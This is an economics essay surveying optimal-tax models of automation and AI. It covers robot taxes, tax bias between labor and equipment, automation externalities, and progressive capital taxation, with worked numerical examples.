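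In Atkinson and Stiglitz's model the tax would achieve nothing. Workers there differ only in how much they produce per hour, so an actuary who is twice as productive as a clerk can always earn the clerk's pay in half the time. The argument for the tax requires that clerks and actuaries be imperfect substitutes and that AI agents affect them differently. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2017), in *Should Robots be Taxed?*, credit Florian Scheuer and Iván Werning with showing how this fits with Diamond and Mirrlees' theorem. The theorem treats $800 earned by a clerk and $800 earned by an actuary as two different goods, which the government should tax at different rates but cannot with a single earnings tax.

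Bill Gates made the robot tax famous in 2017 with a different argument, that it should replace the tax revenue lost when robots take jobs. In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, automation increases total tax revenue, so the government has no loss to make up, and a robot tax is useful only because it changes wages.

### Workers who never change occupation

In a 2014 model by Ctirad Slavík and Hakki Yazici, the tax is permanent. People live forever, and their skill level, high or low, never changes. Firms use two kinds of capital, equipment (roughly, machines) and structures (roughly, buildings). Equipment raises the productivity of high-skilled workers more than that of low-skilled workers, so taxing it narrows the pay gap between them.

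Bastani and Waldenström report that the best tax rate on equipment was at least 27 percentage points higher than the rate on structures, both in the early years and in the steady state. Taxing the two at different rates raised welfare by about 0.4 percent of lifetime consumption, or $200 a year for a household that spends $50,000. According to Guerreiro and colleagues, the best capital taxes in this model start high and rise until the steady state. Chamley's path instead starts at a very high rate and falls to zero.

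Werning showed in 2007 that the optimal tax on capital is still zero when workers differ in ability but are perfect substitutes. The permanent tax on equipment therefore comes from the effect of machines on relative wages. It also depends on the assumption that low-skilled workers and their descendants never acquire more skill.

### Workers who choose an occupation once

Guerreiro and colleagues instead assume that people choose between routine and non-routine work before they start their careers and cannot switch before they retire. In their model, training for non-routine work costs some people more than others. Robots replace routine workers, complement non-routine workers and get cheaper every decade. Under the current US tax system, this greatly increases inequality and leaves people in routine jobs substantially worse off.

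The best tax on robots is 7 percent in the first decade, 3 percent in the second, 1 percent in the third and zero after that, once the last workers who chose their occupation before the policy began have retired.

The government faces a different problem with each generation. A 45-year-old clerk chose her job long ago, so paying her more generously cannot change that choice. The government only has to worry that actuaries her age will cut their hours to collect the same payment, and a tax on robots makes that harder to do.

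An 18-year-old who has not yet chosen an occupation may skip the training to become an actuary if the government is too generous to clerks. She would then earn a clerk's wage and work a clerk's hours, so an automation tax that raises clerks' wages does not discourage her from becoming one. The government can help clerks of her generation just as well with transfers that do not waste output. It keeps her in training by treating future clerks less generously than today's. Saez found in 2004 that production efficiency holds generally when people choose their occupation but not their hours.

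Guerreiro and colleagues cite evidence for this division between old and young. Rodrigo Adão, Martin Beraja and Nitya Pandalai-Nayar estimated that older generations hardly change occupation when relative wages change, while new generations respond strongly.

Phasing out the robot tax requires the government to promise not to bring it back. In thirty years there will be new clerks who can no longer switch occupations, and the government will want to tax robots again to help them. If young people expect this, fewer of them will train for other work. The government will also want to break a promise not to tax existing wealth.

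The path also assumes that young people know which occupations will be safe. Someone who trained as an actuary because AI agents could not do the job may find at 35 that they can, and she is then as stuck as the older clerk. If AI keeps reaching new occupations faster than people retire from old ones, some generation of workers will always be stranded, and the reason for the tax will remain.

### How large the tax would be

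The rates so far depend on how complete models of machines' effects on wages are built. Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning (2023) instead looked for a formula based on a few quantities that economists can estimate. Their reasoning is simplest if people's well-being rises in proportion to their spending.

Rank workers by wage, and suppose that 1 percent more robots widens the proportional gap between neighboring wages by η percent. A wider gap makes it easier for a better-paid worker to imitate the one just below. If the government wants to keep everyone as well off as before without encouraging imitation, the lower-paid worker's hours have to fall by η·ε / (1 + ε) percent, where ε again measures how strongly people's hours respond to after-tax pay. For every dollar of earnings lost this way, the government loses the tax on it. A firm that buys a robot ignores this loss, so the best tax on robots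 charges the firm for it:

t = T′ · [ε / (1 + ε)] · η · (W / R)

Here T′ is the marginal tax rate on earnings, W is total wages and R is total spending on robots. Suppose T′ is 30 percent, ε is 0.5, η is 0.005 and firms spend 60 times as much on wages as on robots. The best tax is then 3 percent of a robot's price.

If spending on robots triples relative to wages and η stays the same, the tax falls to 1 percent. This is one way the best tax can fall as automation spreads, even while inequality rises. A 1 percent increase in the number of robots still widens the gaps by the same amount, but it now involves three times as much spending, so each dollar widens them a third as much. The formula also sets the robot tax at zero if the government does not tax earnings. The robot tax repairs part of the harm that the earnings tax does, so its benefit can't be much larger than that harm.

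According to Bastani and Waldenström, Costinot and Werning's estimates imply small, positive taxes on robots, which bring little gain if the government has set its income tax well. Bastani and Waldenström also note that the method is valid only for small changes from today's economy. The effect of adding one industrial robot in 2015 is therefore a poor guide to an economy in which AI agents can process every insurance claim.

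Uwe Thuemmel (2023) reaches similar conclusions with a one-period model of routine, non-routine cognitive and non-routine manual occupations. Routine workers are typically in the middle of the pay scale, so if a tax on robots raises a clerk's pay, it narrows the gap with the actuary above her but widens the gap with the cleaner below. It is therefore unclear in advance whether the government should tax or subsidize robots. In Thuemmel's calibrated model, it should subsidize robots while they are expensive and tax them once they are cheap. If the government can also reform the income tax, that reform produces nearly all of the gain, and taxing robots differently from other capital adds a negligible amount.

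### When AI replaces the better paid

In these models, robots replace lower-paid workers and complement higher-paid ones. AI agents may do the opposite, replacing clerks, programmers and actuaries but not electricians. Growiec and colleagues adapted Slavík and Yazici's model to this case. In their model, each person is permanently either a cognitive or a manual worker. Traditional capital raises cognitive pay relative to manual pay, and AI lowers it. AI may still raise both wages, as long as manual pay rises proportionally more.

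Suppose a clerk earns $30 an hour and an electrician earns $25. The clerk can earn the electrician's weekly $1,000 in about 33 hours, so she might cut her hours to match the electrician's income. AI narrows the gap between their wages, which makes cutting her hours less attractive. The government should therefore subsidize AI and tax traditional capital, the opposite of what supporters of a robot tax expect.

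If agents push the clerk's wage down to $20, the roles change. The electrician can now earn the clerk's $800 in 32 hours, and more AI makes this easier for him. Growiec and colleagues define the threshold with an incentive constraint, which requires that manual workers gain nothing by imitating cognitive workers:

Σ βᵗ [u(c_m) − ν(l_m)] ≥ Σ βᵗ [u(c_c) − ν(l_c · w_c / w_m)]

The subscripts m and c stand for manual and cognitive workers, c is consumption, l is hours, w is the wage, u is the satisfaction from consumption and ν is the dissatisfaction from working. The sums run over all future years. The left side is a manual worker's lifetime well-being if he works the hours meant for him. The right side is his lifetime well-being if he earns only what a cognitive worker earns, which takes him l_c·w_c/w_m hours.

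It becomes optimal to tax AI when this constraint binds, meaning that the two sides are equal and the planner would do better if it could ignore the constraint, while the matching constraint on cognitive workers has slack. The tax on the return to AI capital is then

τ_AI = −μ · ν′(l_c · w_c / w_m) · l_c · [∂(w_c / w_m) / ∂AI] / [λ · ∂F/∂AI]

where μ is what the planner would gain if the constraint were slightly looser, λ is the value of an extra unit of output and ∂F/∂AI is what another unit of AI adds to the economy's resources. More AI lowers cognitive pay relative to manual pay, so the term in the first square brackets is negative and the tax is positive. Past the threshold, traditional capital and manual work should receive subsidies.

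The threshold is roughly the point at which manual pay overtakes cognitive pay, because the binding constraint is on manual workers, and a planner who cares equally about both types will usually find that the better-paid type is tempted to imitate the other. Growiec and colleagues loosely describe the threshold as the point at which cognitive workers consider switching to manual jobs, but nobody in the model can change type.

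They do not estimate how near it is or how high the tax should be. Early studies found that AI assistants narrowed differences between workers. In one that Bastani and Waldenström describe, an assistant for customer support agents raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 14 percent, and nearly all of the gain went to inexperienced and low-skilled staff. But that study compared people in the same job, and the assistant helped them rather than replacing them, so it provides little evidence about clerks and electricians.

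A universal basic income does not change these results, because it gives everyone the same amount and does not affect relative wages. Retraining could change them. If young people who would have become clerks can become electricians instead, the reasoning of Guerreiro and colleagues suggests that the tax on AI should also be temporary.

### Models that find little or no automation tax

In *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era*, Nakatani and Miyamoto (2026) compare four taxes in a model of the US economy. One percent of the population owns all the capital, and everyone else lives on wages and transfers. Automation capital replaces unskilled workers, with an elasticity of substitution of 1.9, and complements skilled workers. Automation capital then becomes 50 percent more productive. Nakatani and Miyamoto change one tax at a time, pay any extra revenue to unskilled workers, and compare the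 resulting steady states.

Nakatani and Miyamoto posted their first version in March 2026 and a revision in July. The best automation tax is zero in both, but the other results changed a great deal:

| Best rate after automation | March version | July version |
|---|---|---|
| Automation tax (none at the start) | 0% | 0% |
| Capital income tax (2.2% at the start) | 0% | 3.6% |
| Tax on unskilled wages (18.4% at the start) | 12.2% | 14.3% |
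| Consumption tax (about 5% at the start) | 3.8% | 66.8% |
| Welfare gain from the best consumption tax | 0.33% | 9.19% |

In the March version of Nakatani and Miyamoto's *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era*, the best policy was a cut in the consumption tax, which helped skilled workers and capitalists and hurt unskilled workers. In the July version, the government raises the consumption tax to 66.8 percent and gives the money to unskilled workers, while output falls by 20.5 percent. They warn readers not to take that rate as a literal recommendation. The best rate was already 63 percent before automation became more productive, so that increase in productivity accounts for only 3.8 points of the 66.8 percent.

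Estimates of the best capital tax rate have changed as well. Nakatani (2024), in *Optimal Taxation in the Automated Era*, a predecessor of this work, put the rate between 22 and 23 percent. One reason to distrust the low rates of 2026 is that they start from a capital tax rate of 2.2 percent, which reflects only revenue from capital gains taxes, while Barro and Chari start from 38 percent. In the March version, Nakatani and Miyamoto note that the best capital tax is positive if capital and labor start at the same tax rate.

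The finding on the automation tax is steadier. In the July version, the best rate is still only 0.2 percent if automation capital becomes 150 percent more productive and 1 percent if it becomes 200 percent more productive. According to the July version, 1 percent is also the highest rate Thuemmel found. The July version's best rate approaches 10 percent only when the elasticity of substitution between automation and unskilled workers is 20, which makes the two nearly interchangeable.

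Kleven and Zidar's *Automation and Optimal Taxation* (2026) models firms that divide production into tasks. According to Bastani and colleagues, it finds that governments should respond to automation with more progressive taxes on labor income. As in Mirrlees' approach, if automation widens wage gaps, the government gains more from taxing high earners heavily and so accepts a larger loss of work.

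More progressive taxes can also affect which machines firms buy. Bastani and Waldenström describe a 2022 model by Jonas Loebbing in which the government cannot tax robots. When it taxes high earners more and low earners less, low-skilled people work more relative to high-skilled people. Firms respond by adopting technology that suits low-skilled workers, and the pay gap narrows.

### Why the answers differ

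In all the models, machines can lower the relative pay of the workers they replace. The models differ in what they assume the government knows about those workers and in how long the workers remain unable to move into other work.

| Model | Can the government pay displaced workers directly? | Can workers change occupation? | Best automation tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slavík and Yazici | No | Never | Equipment taxed at least 27 points more than structures, permanently |
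| Guerreiro and colleagues | No | Only before their careers start | 7%, 3%, 1%, then 0% |
| Growiec and colleagues | No | Never | A subsidy before the threshold, a tax after it |
| Nakatani and Miyamoto | Yes | Never | 0%, unless automation is very productive or a very close substitute |

In Nakatani and Miyamoto's model, the government can send money only to unskilled workers. Skilled workers cannot claim it by working less, so the automation tax no longer serves the purpose it had in the example of the clerk and the actuary. The tax can still raise unskilled wages and revenue, but the consumption tax raises more revenue and does not discourage firms from using machines.

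How well a government can identify displaced workers in practice depends on how they were displaced. It can identify clerks whose department has closed. But if an insurer keeps its clerks and cuts their pay to match the cost of AI agents, the government cannot tell them from people who chose to earn less. An automation tax is more useful in the second case because it raises every clerk's pay without the government having to identify them.

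Nakatani and Miyamoto also compare only steady states. In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, the steady-state tax on robots is zero too, so the same comparison would miss the three decades in which the tax helps. Steady-state comparisons make capital taxes look especially bad because, as in Judd's model, the capital stock has finished shrinking by the time the economy reaches a steady state.

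Kleven and Zidar's answer is compatible with a small automation tax. Costinot, Werning and Thuemmel all find that the tax adds little once the income tax is well designed. The tax would add more if a legislature refused to reform the income tax, but a legislature that won't raise taxes on high earners may not want to tax robots either.

The tax also assumes that the government can tell automation capital from other capital, which may be hard if the insurer runs its AI agents on the same servers as its email. Özlem Kina, Slavík and Yazici (2023) assume the government cannot tell them apart. In their model, workers face unpredictable wages and the government taxes all capital income at one rate. Bastani and Waldenström report that the best rate is 60 percent when capital complements skilled workers, compared with 48 percent in the same model without that feature. The extra 12 percentage points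 serve the same purpose as a robot tax, but they also apply to capital that replaces no workers.

Even under the assumptions most favorable to it, the automation tax works only while clerks still process some claims. If agents process all of them, and a moderate tax would not make clerks competitive again, the tax makes insurance more expensive without raising anyone's wage. The former clerks then depend on whatever the government pays them, and it could finance those payments with a less harmful tax.

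## The case for taxing automation because firms automate too much

Supporters of the automation taxes in the previous section accept some lost output so that the government can do more for displaced workers. Other economists argue that an automation tax can make the economy as a whole better off, because firms already replace workers in some cases where doing so leaves society poorer. On this view, even a government with no interest in redistribution would have reason to prevent those replacements.

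An insurer deciding whether to replace a clerk with an AI agent compares what the two cost. It has no reason to count the taxes the government loses if she stops working, the hardship of a layoff for someone who cannot borrow, or the sales other firms lose when she spends less. Economists have modeled each of these omissions separately.

### How a labor tax leads to too much automation

Suppose a clerk will do a job for $50,000 a year after tax, which is what her time is worth to her. An AI agent that does the same job would also cost $50,000 a year without taxes. Of this, $40,000 pays for power and for replacing worn-out or outdated equipment, and $10,000 is the return that investors require. Both choices use resources of equal value.

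With a 25.5 percent tax on labor and a 10 percent tax on the return to equipment, the insurer must pay $67,100 for the clerk to keep $50,000. The agent costs $51,100, because the equipment tax applies only to the investors' return. The insurer therefore saves $16,000 by replacing her, even though society saves nothing.

The insurer would replace the clerk even if the agent cost $60,000 before tax. It would pay $61,100 including tax and save $6,000. If the clerk stopped working, the government would lose $17,100 in tax on her pay and gain $1,100 from the agent, so society would be $10,000 worse off. But if she moved to another job at the same pay, society would gain, because her new employer would get work worth $67,100. The argument therefore requires automation to reduce total employment, not just move people between jobs.

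Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, model production as many tasks, ranked by how much better people are at them than machines. Firms give machines every task up to a threshold, where a machine and a worker cost the same. Automating the last task before the threshold saves a firm almost nothing, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so" automation, but it still displaces a worker. If high labor taxes have already pushed employment below its efficient level, giving that task back to a person barely reduces output and adds a job worth having.

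Acemoglu and colleagues also include a labor market friction in their model, in which jobs pay more than workers' time is worth to them. Most studies find that people who lose a job permanently lose 5 to 25 percent of their earnings, which suggests that such a gap exists. The gap, which they set at 15 percent, reduces employment in the same way as a tax on labor.

### US tax rates on workers and machines

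The example uses the tax rates that Acemoglu and colleagues estimated for the United States in the 2010s. The 25.5 percent rate on labor consists mainly of a 15.3 percent payroll tax and an average income tax of about 10 percent. Counting the benefits that people lose when they find work raises it to 33.5 percent. The rate on equipment and software fell from about 20 percent in 2000 to 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after the 2017 tax reform.

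About half of the fall between 2000 and the 2010s came from rules that let companies deduct the cost of equipment sooner. When a company can deduct the whole cost at once (expensing), the corporate tax works like the cash-flow tax described earlier. The difference is that companies can also deduct interest, which can turn the tax into a subsidy.

Congress made full expensing of equipment permanent in 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *CRS Model Estimates of Marginal Effective Tax Rates on Investment* (2025) estimates the marginal effective tax rate on new corporate investment at 3.3 percent for equipment, 1.8 percent for software and 22.1 percent for commercial buildings. The rate is −21.2 percent for equipment bought entirely with debt, and −47.2 percent for research and development because it also earns a tax credit. Developing an AI model may therefore be heavily subsidized, to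 the extent that its costs qualify. These estimates use the legal corporate tax rate, while Acemoglu and colleagues use the average rate companies paid, so the two sets are not exactly comparable.

The table applies several pairs of rates to the clerk and the agent that would each cost $50,000 without taxes.

| Tax system | Rate on labor | Rate on the return to equipment | Cost of the clerk | Cost of the agent | Saving from replacing her |
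|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2010s | 25.5% | 10% | $67,100 | $51,100 | $16,000 |
| Same, with the 2025 equipment rate | 25.5% | 3.3% | $67,100 | $50,300 | $16,800 |
| Equal rates | 25.5% | 25.5% | $67,100 | $53,400 | $13,700 |
| Best rates in the model | 18.2% | 26.7% | $61,100 | $53,600 | $7,500 |

The recent tax cuts on equipment hardly change the insurer's choice, because the tax falls on the investors' return, which is only a fifth of the AI agent's cost. The labor tax falls on everything the clerk earns, so cutting it narrows the gap much more.

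### Why equal treatment comes before an automation tax

In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, the best tax rates on capital and labor satisfy

τ_K / (1 − τ_K) = m / ε_K

τ_L / (1 − τ_L) = m / ε_L − ρ·(1 − m)

where ε_K and ε_L measure how strongly the supply of capital and labor responds to after-tax pay, ρ is the labor market friction, and m is a number between zero and one that rises with the government's need for revenue. They set ε_K at 0.65, ε_L at 0.7 and ρ at 0.15. The best rates are then 26.65 percent on capital and 18.22 percent on labor. Without the friction, and with m unchanged, the labor rate would be about 25 percent. Since capital and labor respond about equally to taxes on these estimates, the government should tax them about equally, and then labor somewhat less because of the friction.

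When tax rates are set optimally, there is no reason to tax automation, even though the agent in the example still costs $7,500 less than the clerk. The government has already cut the labor tax to the point where the value of further jobs no longer exceeds the cost of the lost revenue. Taxing agents as well would keep people in tasks that machines do more cheaply, and Diamond and Mirrlees' case against taxing firms' purchases applies again.

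An automation tax is useful when the government cannot reach those rates, for instance because the legislature will not cut payroll taxes or capital would leave the country. Acemoglu and colleagues simulated several reforms of the 2010s tax system. Under an automation tax of 10.15 percent, a firm automates a task only if doing so cuts its cost by more than 10.15 percent.

| | Best rates on labor and capital | Automation tax alone | Automation tax and a lower capital tax | Automation tax and a lower labor tax |
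|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation tax | none | 10.15% | 12.9% | 13.07% |
| Employment | +4.02% | +1.14% | +1.59% | +1.96% |
| Labor share | +0.78 points | +1.93 points | +2.44 points | +2.54 points |
| Welfare, as a share of consumption | +0.38% | +0.09% | +0.14% | +0.18% |

The automation tax alone raises the labor share more than twice as much as the best tax rates do, but achieves only a quarter of the welfare gain. A government that chose between them based on the labor share would therefore pick the reform with the smaller welfare gain.

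The third reform cuts the capital tax from 10 to 8.39 percent while taxing automation more heavily. Adding machines to tasks they already do makes workers in other tasks more productive. Machines displace workers only when they spread to new tasks, so the automation tax applies only to tasks above a threshold, where workers still have an advantage.

A tax on every token is much blunter, because it would also raise the price of AI in tasks where AI is far cheaper than a person, and there it would save few jobs. The economist Raghuram Rajan proposes such a tax in Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs* (2026), partly because US firms pay social security contributions for workers but not for AI. He would start with a low rate and raise it gradually.

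Even a tax aimed only at so-so automation could do harm. Lawrence Katz, commenting on Acemoglu and colleagues, gives the example of self-driving trucks, which might at first save little and displace many drivers, but later make long-distance transport so cheap that new markets and jobs appear.

Acemoglu still puts equal tax treatment of labor and capital first. In The Hamilton Project's *Building pro-worker AI* (2026), he, David Autor and Simon Johnson urge governments to bring the marginal taxes on hiring and training workers closer to those on equipment and software.

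### Whether the tax code really favors machines

Opponents dispute the estimated tax bias toward machines. Michel, in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, points out that firms have always deducted wages in the year they pay them, so expensing treats machines the same way rather than subsidizing them. Muresianu, in *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, adds that the law still penalizes most long-lived assets by making firms deduct their cost over many years. Both are right about the firm's own tax return. But the estimates of Acemoglu and colleagues also include the taxes that workers pay on wages and savers pay on returns, which affect how much firms must pay for labor and capital.

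Michel's stronger objection is that workers bear the payroll tax through lower take-home pay, so it does not make them more expensive to employ. If the clerk in the example would work for any wage, the insurer would pay her $50,000, she would keep $37,250, and the tax would give the insurer no reason to replace her. If she bore half of the tax, the insurer's saving from replacing her would be roughly half as large. Michel accepts that, with a labor elasticity of 0.7, employers bear some of the tax and some people work less because of it.

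He also argues that the rate on capital only looks low because expensing moves deductions forward and raises taxes later. Eric Zwick raised a similar concern about the method of Acemoglu and colleagues, which relies on taxes companies paid in particular years. But the Congressional Research Service counts deductions and taxes over an investment's whole life, discounted to the present, and finds even lower rates for equipment and software. Michel's own figures for capital, in the mid-20s to mid-30s, are average rates, but a firm deciding whether to automate one more task responds to the marginal rate.

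The elasticity of capital supply is the assumption that matters most. Robert Hall called any value below one extremely low, and Zwick cites estimates between 6 and 14, roughly ten times or more what Acemoglu and colleagues assume. With an elasticity of 6 and the same m, their formula gives a capital tax of about 4 percent, close to today's rate on equipment. Replacing the lost revenue would raise m and push the formula's rates on both capital and labor up somewhat. The code could then tax labor too heavily without taxing equipment too lightly.

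Acemoglu replied that the high estimates measure how easily one firm can obtain capital, not how much the whole population saves. He and his coauthors relied on wealth tax reforms in small European economies, which imply values between 0.2 and 0.65 over four to eight years. Hall answers that a few very rich people supply most capital, so typical savers' behavior is a poor guide. His point would matter more if few people owned AI capital.

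### Workers who cannot borrow through a layoff

Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi find that firms automate too much even without taxes. According to the summary of their argument in *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026), displaced workers need time to move to new work and cannot borrow enough in the meantime, and firms ignore the harm to these workers.

Suppose a clerk at an insurance company spends $45,000 a year and loses $20,000 of income while she retrains. If she could borrow the $20,000 at 5 percent, paying the interest would reduce her spending to about $44,000 a year. Because no bank will lend against a job she does not yet have, she has to cut her spending to $25,000 for that year. The insurer saves the same amount by automating her job whether or not she can borrow, so it lays her off at the same time either way.

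The loss arises because the clerk cannot borrow, so even a government that did not favor the clerk over the insurer's shareholders would want to reduce it. Slower automation reduces the loss because fewer people are between jobs at once and more can move or retire before their jobs disappear. A tax that starts high and falls over time would suit this purpose.

Lending to displaced workers or paying them more generous unemployment insurance would correct the problem more directly than a tax, without delaying lower insurance premiums for everyone else. As with the redistributive automation tax, the case for this tax is strongest where a government cannot identify displaced workers or reach them quickly.

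### Customers that nobody counts

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas have a different explanation, which depends on competition. When displaced workers buy less, the firm that laid them off bears only a small part of the lost sales.

In their model, identical firms choose what share of their tasks to automate, and each further task costs more to integrate into the business. Suppose ten insurers can each replace $60,000 clerks with $20,000 agents. New jobs or benefits replace 30 percent of a displaced clerk's pay, and workers spend half of their income in the sector. The sector then loses

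ℓ = λ·(1 − η)·w = 0.5 × 0.7 × $60,000 = $21,000

in sales per clerk, where λ is the share of income that workers spend in the sector, η is the share of lost pay that they recover and w is the wage. The insurer that lays her off loses a tenth of this, or $2,100, and its nine rivals lose $18,900.

Each insurer therefore automates until integrating the next agent costs $37,900, which is the $40,000 saving minus $2,100. If the ten decided together, they would stop when that cost reached $19,000 and automate about half as much. Each insurer earns more by going past $19,000 whatever the others do, but all ten end up with lower profits than if they had all stopped there. The gap between the two stopping points is wider with more competitors and disappears for a monopolist, which bears the whole loss of sales.

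A tax on profits does not help. Consider a clerk whose replacement costs $30,000 to integrate:

| | Gain to the insurer from replacing her |
|---|---|
| No tax | $40,000 − $2,100 − $30,000 = $7,900 |
| 30% tax on profits | 0.7 × $7,900 = $5,530 |
| Tax of $18,900 per automated task | $7,900 − $18,900 = −$11,000 |

The profit tax shrinks every gain and loss by the same proportion, so a replacement that was profitable before the tax is still profitable after it. The insurer's best choice satisfies (1 − t)·(s − ℓ/N − kα) = 0, where t is the tax rate, s the saving per task, ℓ the sales all firms together lose per automated task, N the number of firms and kα the integration cost when a share α of tasks is automated. The factor 1 − t cancels, so the tax doesn't affect the choice. A tax of τ per automated task does, because it changes the second bracket to s − τ − ℓ/N − kα. Setting τ at ℓ·(1 − 1/N),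 here $18,900, charges the insurer for exactly the sales its rivals lose.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call the first tax a capital income tax, but it applies only to profit left after the insurer has paid the full price of the agent, which includes the return to those who financed it. A tax on the normal return to AI capital would raise the $20,000 price and so discourage automation somewhat.

The loss depends heavily on λ. People do not spend half their income on insurance. If they spent 5 percent, the loss per clerk would be $2,100 and the right tax $1,890. A share of one half makes sense only if the sector represents much of the economy, but then the owners' extra spending also returns to the sector, which narrows the gap.

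The welfare measure is also incomplete because it adds up profits and wages but leaves out gains to customers. The ten insurers sell as many policies as before at lower prices, so part of the revenue they lose is a gain to their customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede this omission for the version of the model in which AI raises output, but it applies to the basic version too. They have shown that competing firms can automate more than would maximize their joint profits, which is a weaker result than showing that society would be better off with less automation.

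If displaced workers moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little, and the right policy would be a subsidy for automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think a tax is more likely to be right, because past layoffs usually led to lasting losses of earnings.

### What happened when machines became cheaper

The United States has cut taxes on equipment repeatedly since 2002, mostly through bonus depreciation, which lets firms deduct part or all of the cost immediately. *Capital Investment and Labor Demand*, by E. Mark Curtis, Daniel Garrett, Eric Ohrn, Kevin Roberts and Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato, uses confidential Census Bureau records to study the effect on manufacturing plants. The tax break is worth most to industries whose equipment would otherwise take many years to deduct, so they compared plants in those industries with other plants, before and after the policy began.

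Plants that benefited more invested more and employed more people, but their average pay and productivity did not rise. Curtis and colleagues conclude that lower costs led the plants to expand, and that equipment complemented production workers rather than replacing them.

Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato found a similar pattern across counties in a 2020 paper. Investment rose by 3.3 percent and employment by 2 percent in counties at the 75th percentile of exposure to the tax break, relative to counties at the 25th, and wages did not change.

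The model of Acemoglu and colleagues also predicts a rise in employment, so such a rise does not by itself refute it. In their simulation, the capital tax cuts between 2000 and the mid-2010s raised the capital stock by 5.64 percent and employment by 1.01 percent, at a cost of about $163,000 in revenue per job. A payroll tax cut of the same size would have cost about $46,000 per job. The evidence from plants and counties is a stronger challenge to the model's mechanism, because it suggests that cheaper equipment mainly led firms to grow, not to take tasks away from workers.

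The studies have limits as well. Plants that expanded may have taken sales and workers from plants that benefited less, and a comparison between the two would count this as a gain. Averages can also hide losers. Zwick cites work by Selale Tuzel and Miao Ben Zhang, who found that firms that bought more equipment because of the tax breaks hired more skilled workers and employed fewer unskilled ones. Most importantly, a press or a cutting machine needs an operator, and an AI agent that processes claims may not. The results are good evidence against the claim that investment tax breaks have already destroyed many factory jobs, and weak evidence about agents. (How closely AI substitutes for workers is a question for later.)

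### A tax rate that follows wages

Any fixed tax on AI is risky if nobody knows whether AI will mostly replace workers or mostly make them more productive. Choi and Connell (2026), in *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, extend a standard model of automation to compare policies in both cases. In their model, a tax designed for an economy where AI replaces workers causes large welfare losses if AI complements them, and a subsidy designed for AI that complements workers fails if AI replaces them.

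They propose a rule that taxes automation when real wages fall and subsidizes it when they rise. It is the only policy they compare that raises welfare in both cases. To implement it, they would first equalize the existing taxes on capital and labor, then introduce a national sales tax on the use of AI. An independent labor market body would tie the tax rate, which could be negative, to changes in real wages or to unemployment caused by AI.

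The rule is attractive because politicians who disagree about AI could accept it in advance, each expecting the wage data to support their view. But average wages can rise just because low-paid workers lose their jobs. Suppose an insurer employs ten clerks at $20 an hour and ten actuaries at $40. If it replaces five clerks with AI agents, the average wage of its staff rises from $30 to $33.33, though nobody has had a raise. A rule based on that average would subsidize the agents. The body could avoid this by following the same people over time, including those who lose their jobs.

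A tax that rose when AI lowered wages would have to separate AI's effect on pay from other causes. A rise in oil prices, for example, lowers real wages, and a tax on AI would not correct that. Estimating what wages would have been without AI is hard, and both AI companies and unions would have reasons to dispute the estimate. The data also arrive late, after firms have reorganized their work and laid people off. A company planning a data center would have to guess the rate for years ahead, and that uncertainty would discourage some investment even if the rate never rose.

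Rising wages also don't prove that firms automate too little. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, automating the last tasks that firms choose to automate can be wasteful even while productivity growth elsewhere raises pay. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, the right policy depends on how displaced workers' incomes change, so higher pay for electricians does not justify subsidizing automation if former clerks earn less than before. A government could equalize existing taxes on capital and labor without forecasting or measuring AI's effect on pay.

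## The case for taxing capital broadly when few people own it

Equal tax rates on labor and capital would stop the tax code from rewarding firms that replace people, but would not change who owns the machines. As wages shrink, what a family owns matters more than what its members can earn. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), economist Philip Trammell and podcast host Dwarkesh Patel conclude that once AI can do all work, a worldwide tax on capital that rises steeply with wealth will be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme.

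Trammell and Patel start from the argument in Thomas Piketty's 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* that rich families pull further ahead with each generation, because they save more and earn higher returns, until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts the process. Trammell and Patel think this account is wrong about the past but will probably hold in the future.

### Why accumulation used to correct itself

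Suppose rich families save enough to raise capital per worker by 10 percent. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, is 0.5, the return on each unit of capital falls by about 17 percent relative to wages, so owners' combined income falls by about 9 percent relative to workers' income. This happens because there are too few workers to run the extra machines, so each new machine lowers the return on the others and raises wages. Any one family still gains by saving more, but when all rich families do so, their combined income falls relative to workers' income.

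If σ is 2, the return on capital falls by only about 5 percent relative to wages, and owners' income rises by about 5 percent relative to workers'. Like most economists, Trammell and Patel think σ has been below 1. They expect it to rise above 1 when AI systems and robots can produce every good, or a close substitute for it, without people. People might still work then, and might even earn high wages, but wages would be a shrinking share of income.

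Other forces that limit inequality would weaken too. Founders of new companies now regularly become richer than heirs to old fortunes, but if AI systems start and run companies, the profits go to whoever already owns the systems. Some heirs waste what they inherit, but families can set up trusts that restrict spending, and AI may make those restrictions easier to enforce. Poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones for about 75 years, because imported machines made their underused workers much more productive. When production no longer needs workers, that advantage disappears, and countries' incomes per person stay roughly proportional to the capital they started with.

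### Two families after full automation

Suppose two families live entirely on the return to their capital. One owns $1 million, earns 8 percent a year and saves half of its income. The other owns $10 million, earns 10 percent and saves 80 percent.

| | Small family | Large family |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of wealth per year | 4% | 8% |
| Wealth at the start | $1 million | $10 million |
| Wealth after 30 years | $3.2 million | $101 million |
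| Wealth after 100 years | $51 million | $22 billion |

The large family starts out 10 times as rich and is 436 times as rich after a century. If the families differed only in their returns, the ratio would be 26, and if they differed only in how much they saved, it would be 98. With the same return and saving rate, it would stay at 10.

A flat tax slows this divergence without stopping it. If the government takes half of both families' returns and they go on saving the same shares of what is left, their wealth grows by 2 and 4 percent a year, and the ratio still reaches 70 after a century. If it takes half of the large family's return and none of the small family's, both fortunes grow by 4 percent and the ratio stays at 10. This is the arithmetic behind making the tax progressive. (These figures leave out whatever the government does with the revenue.)

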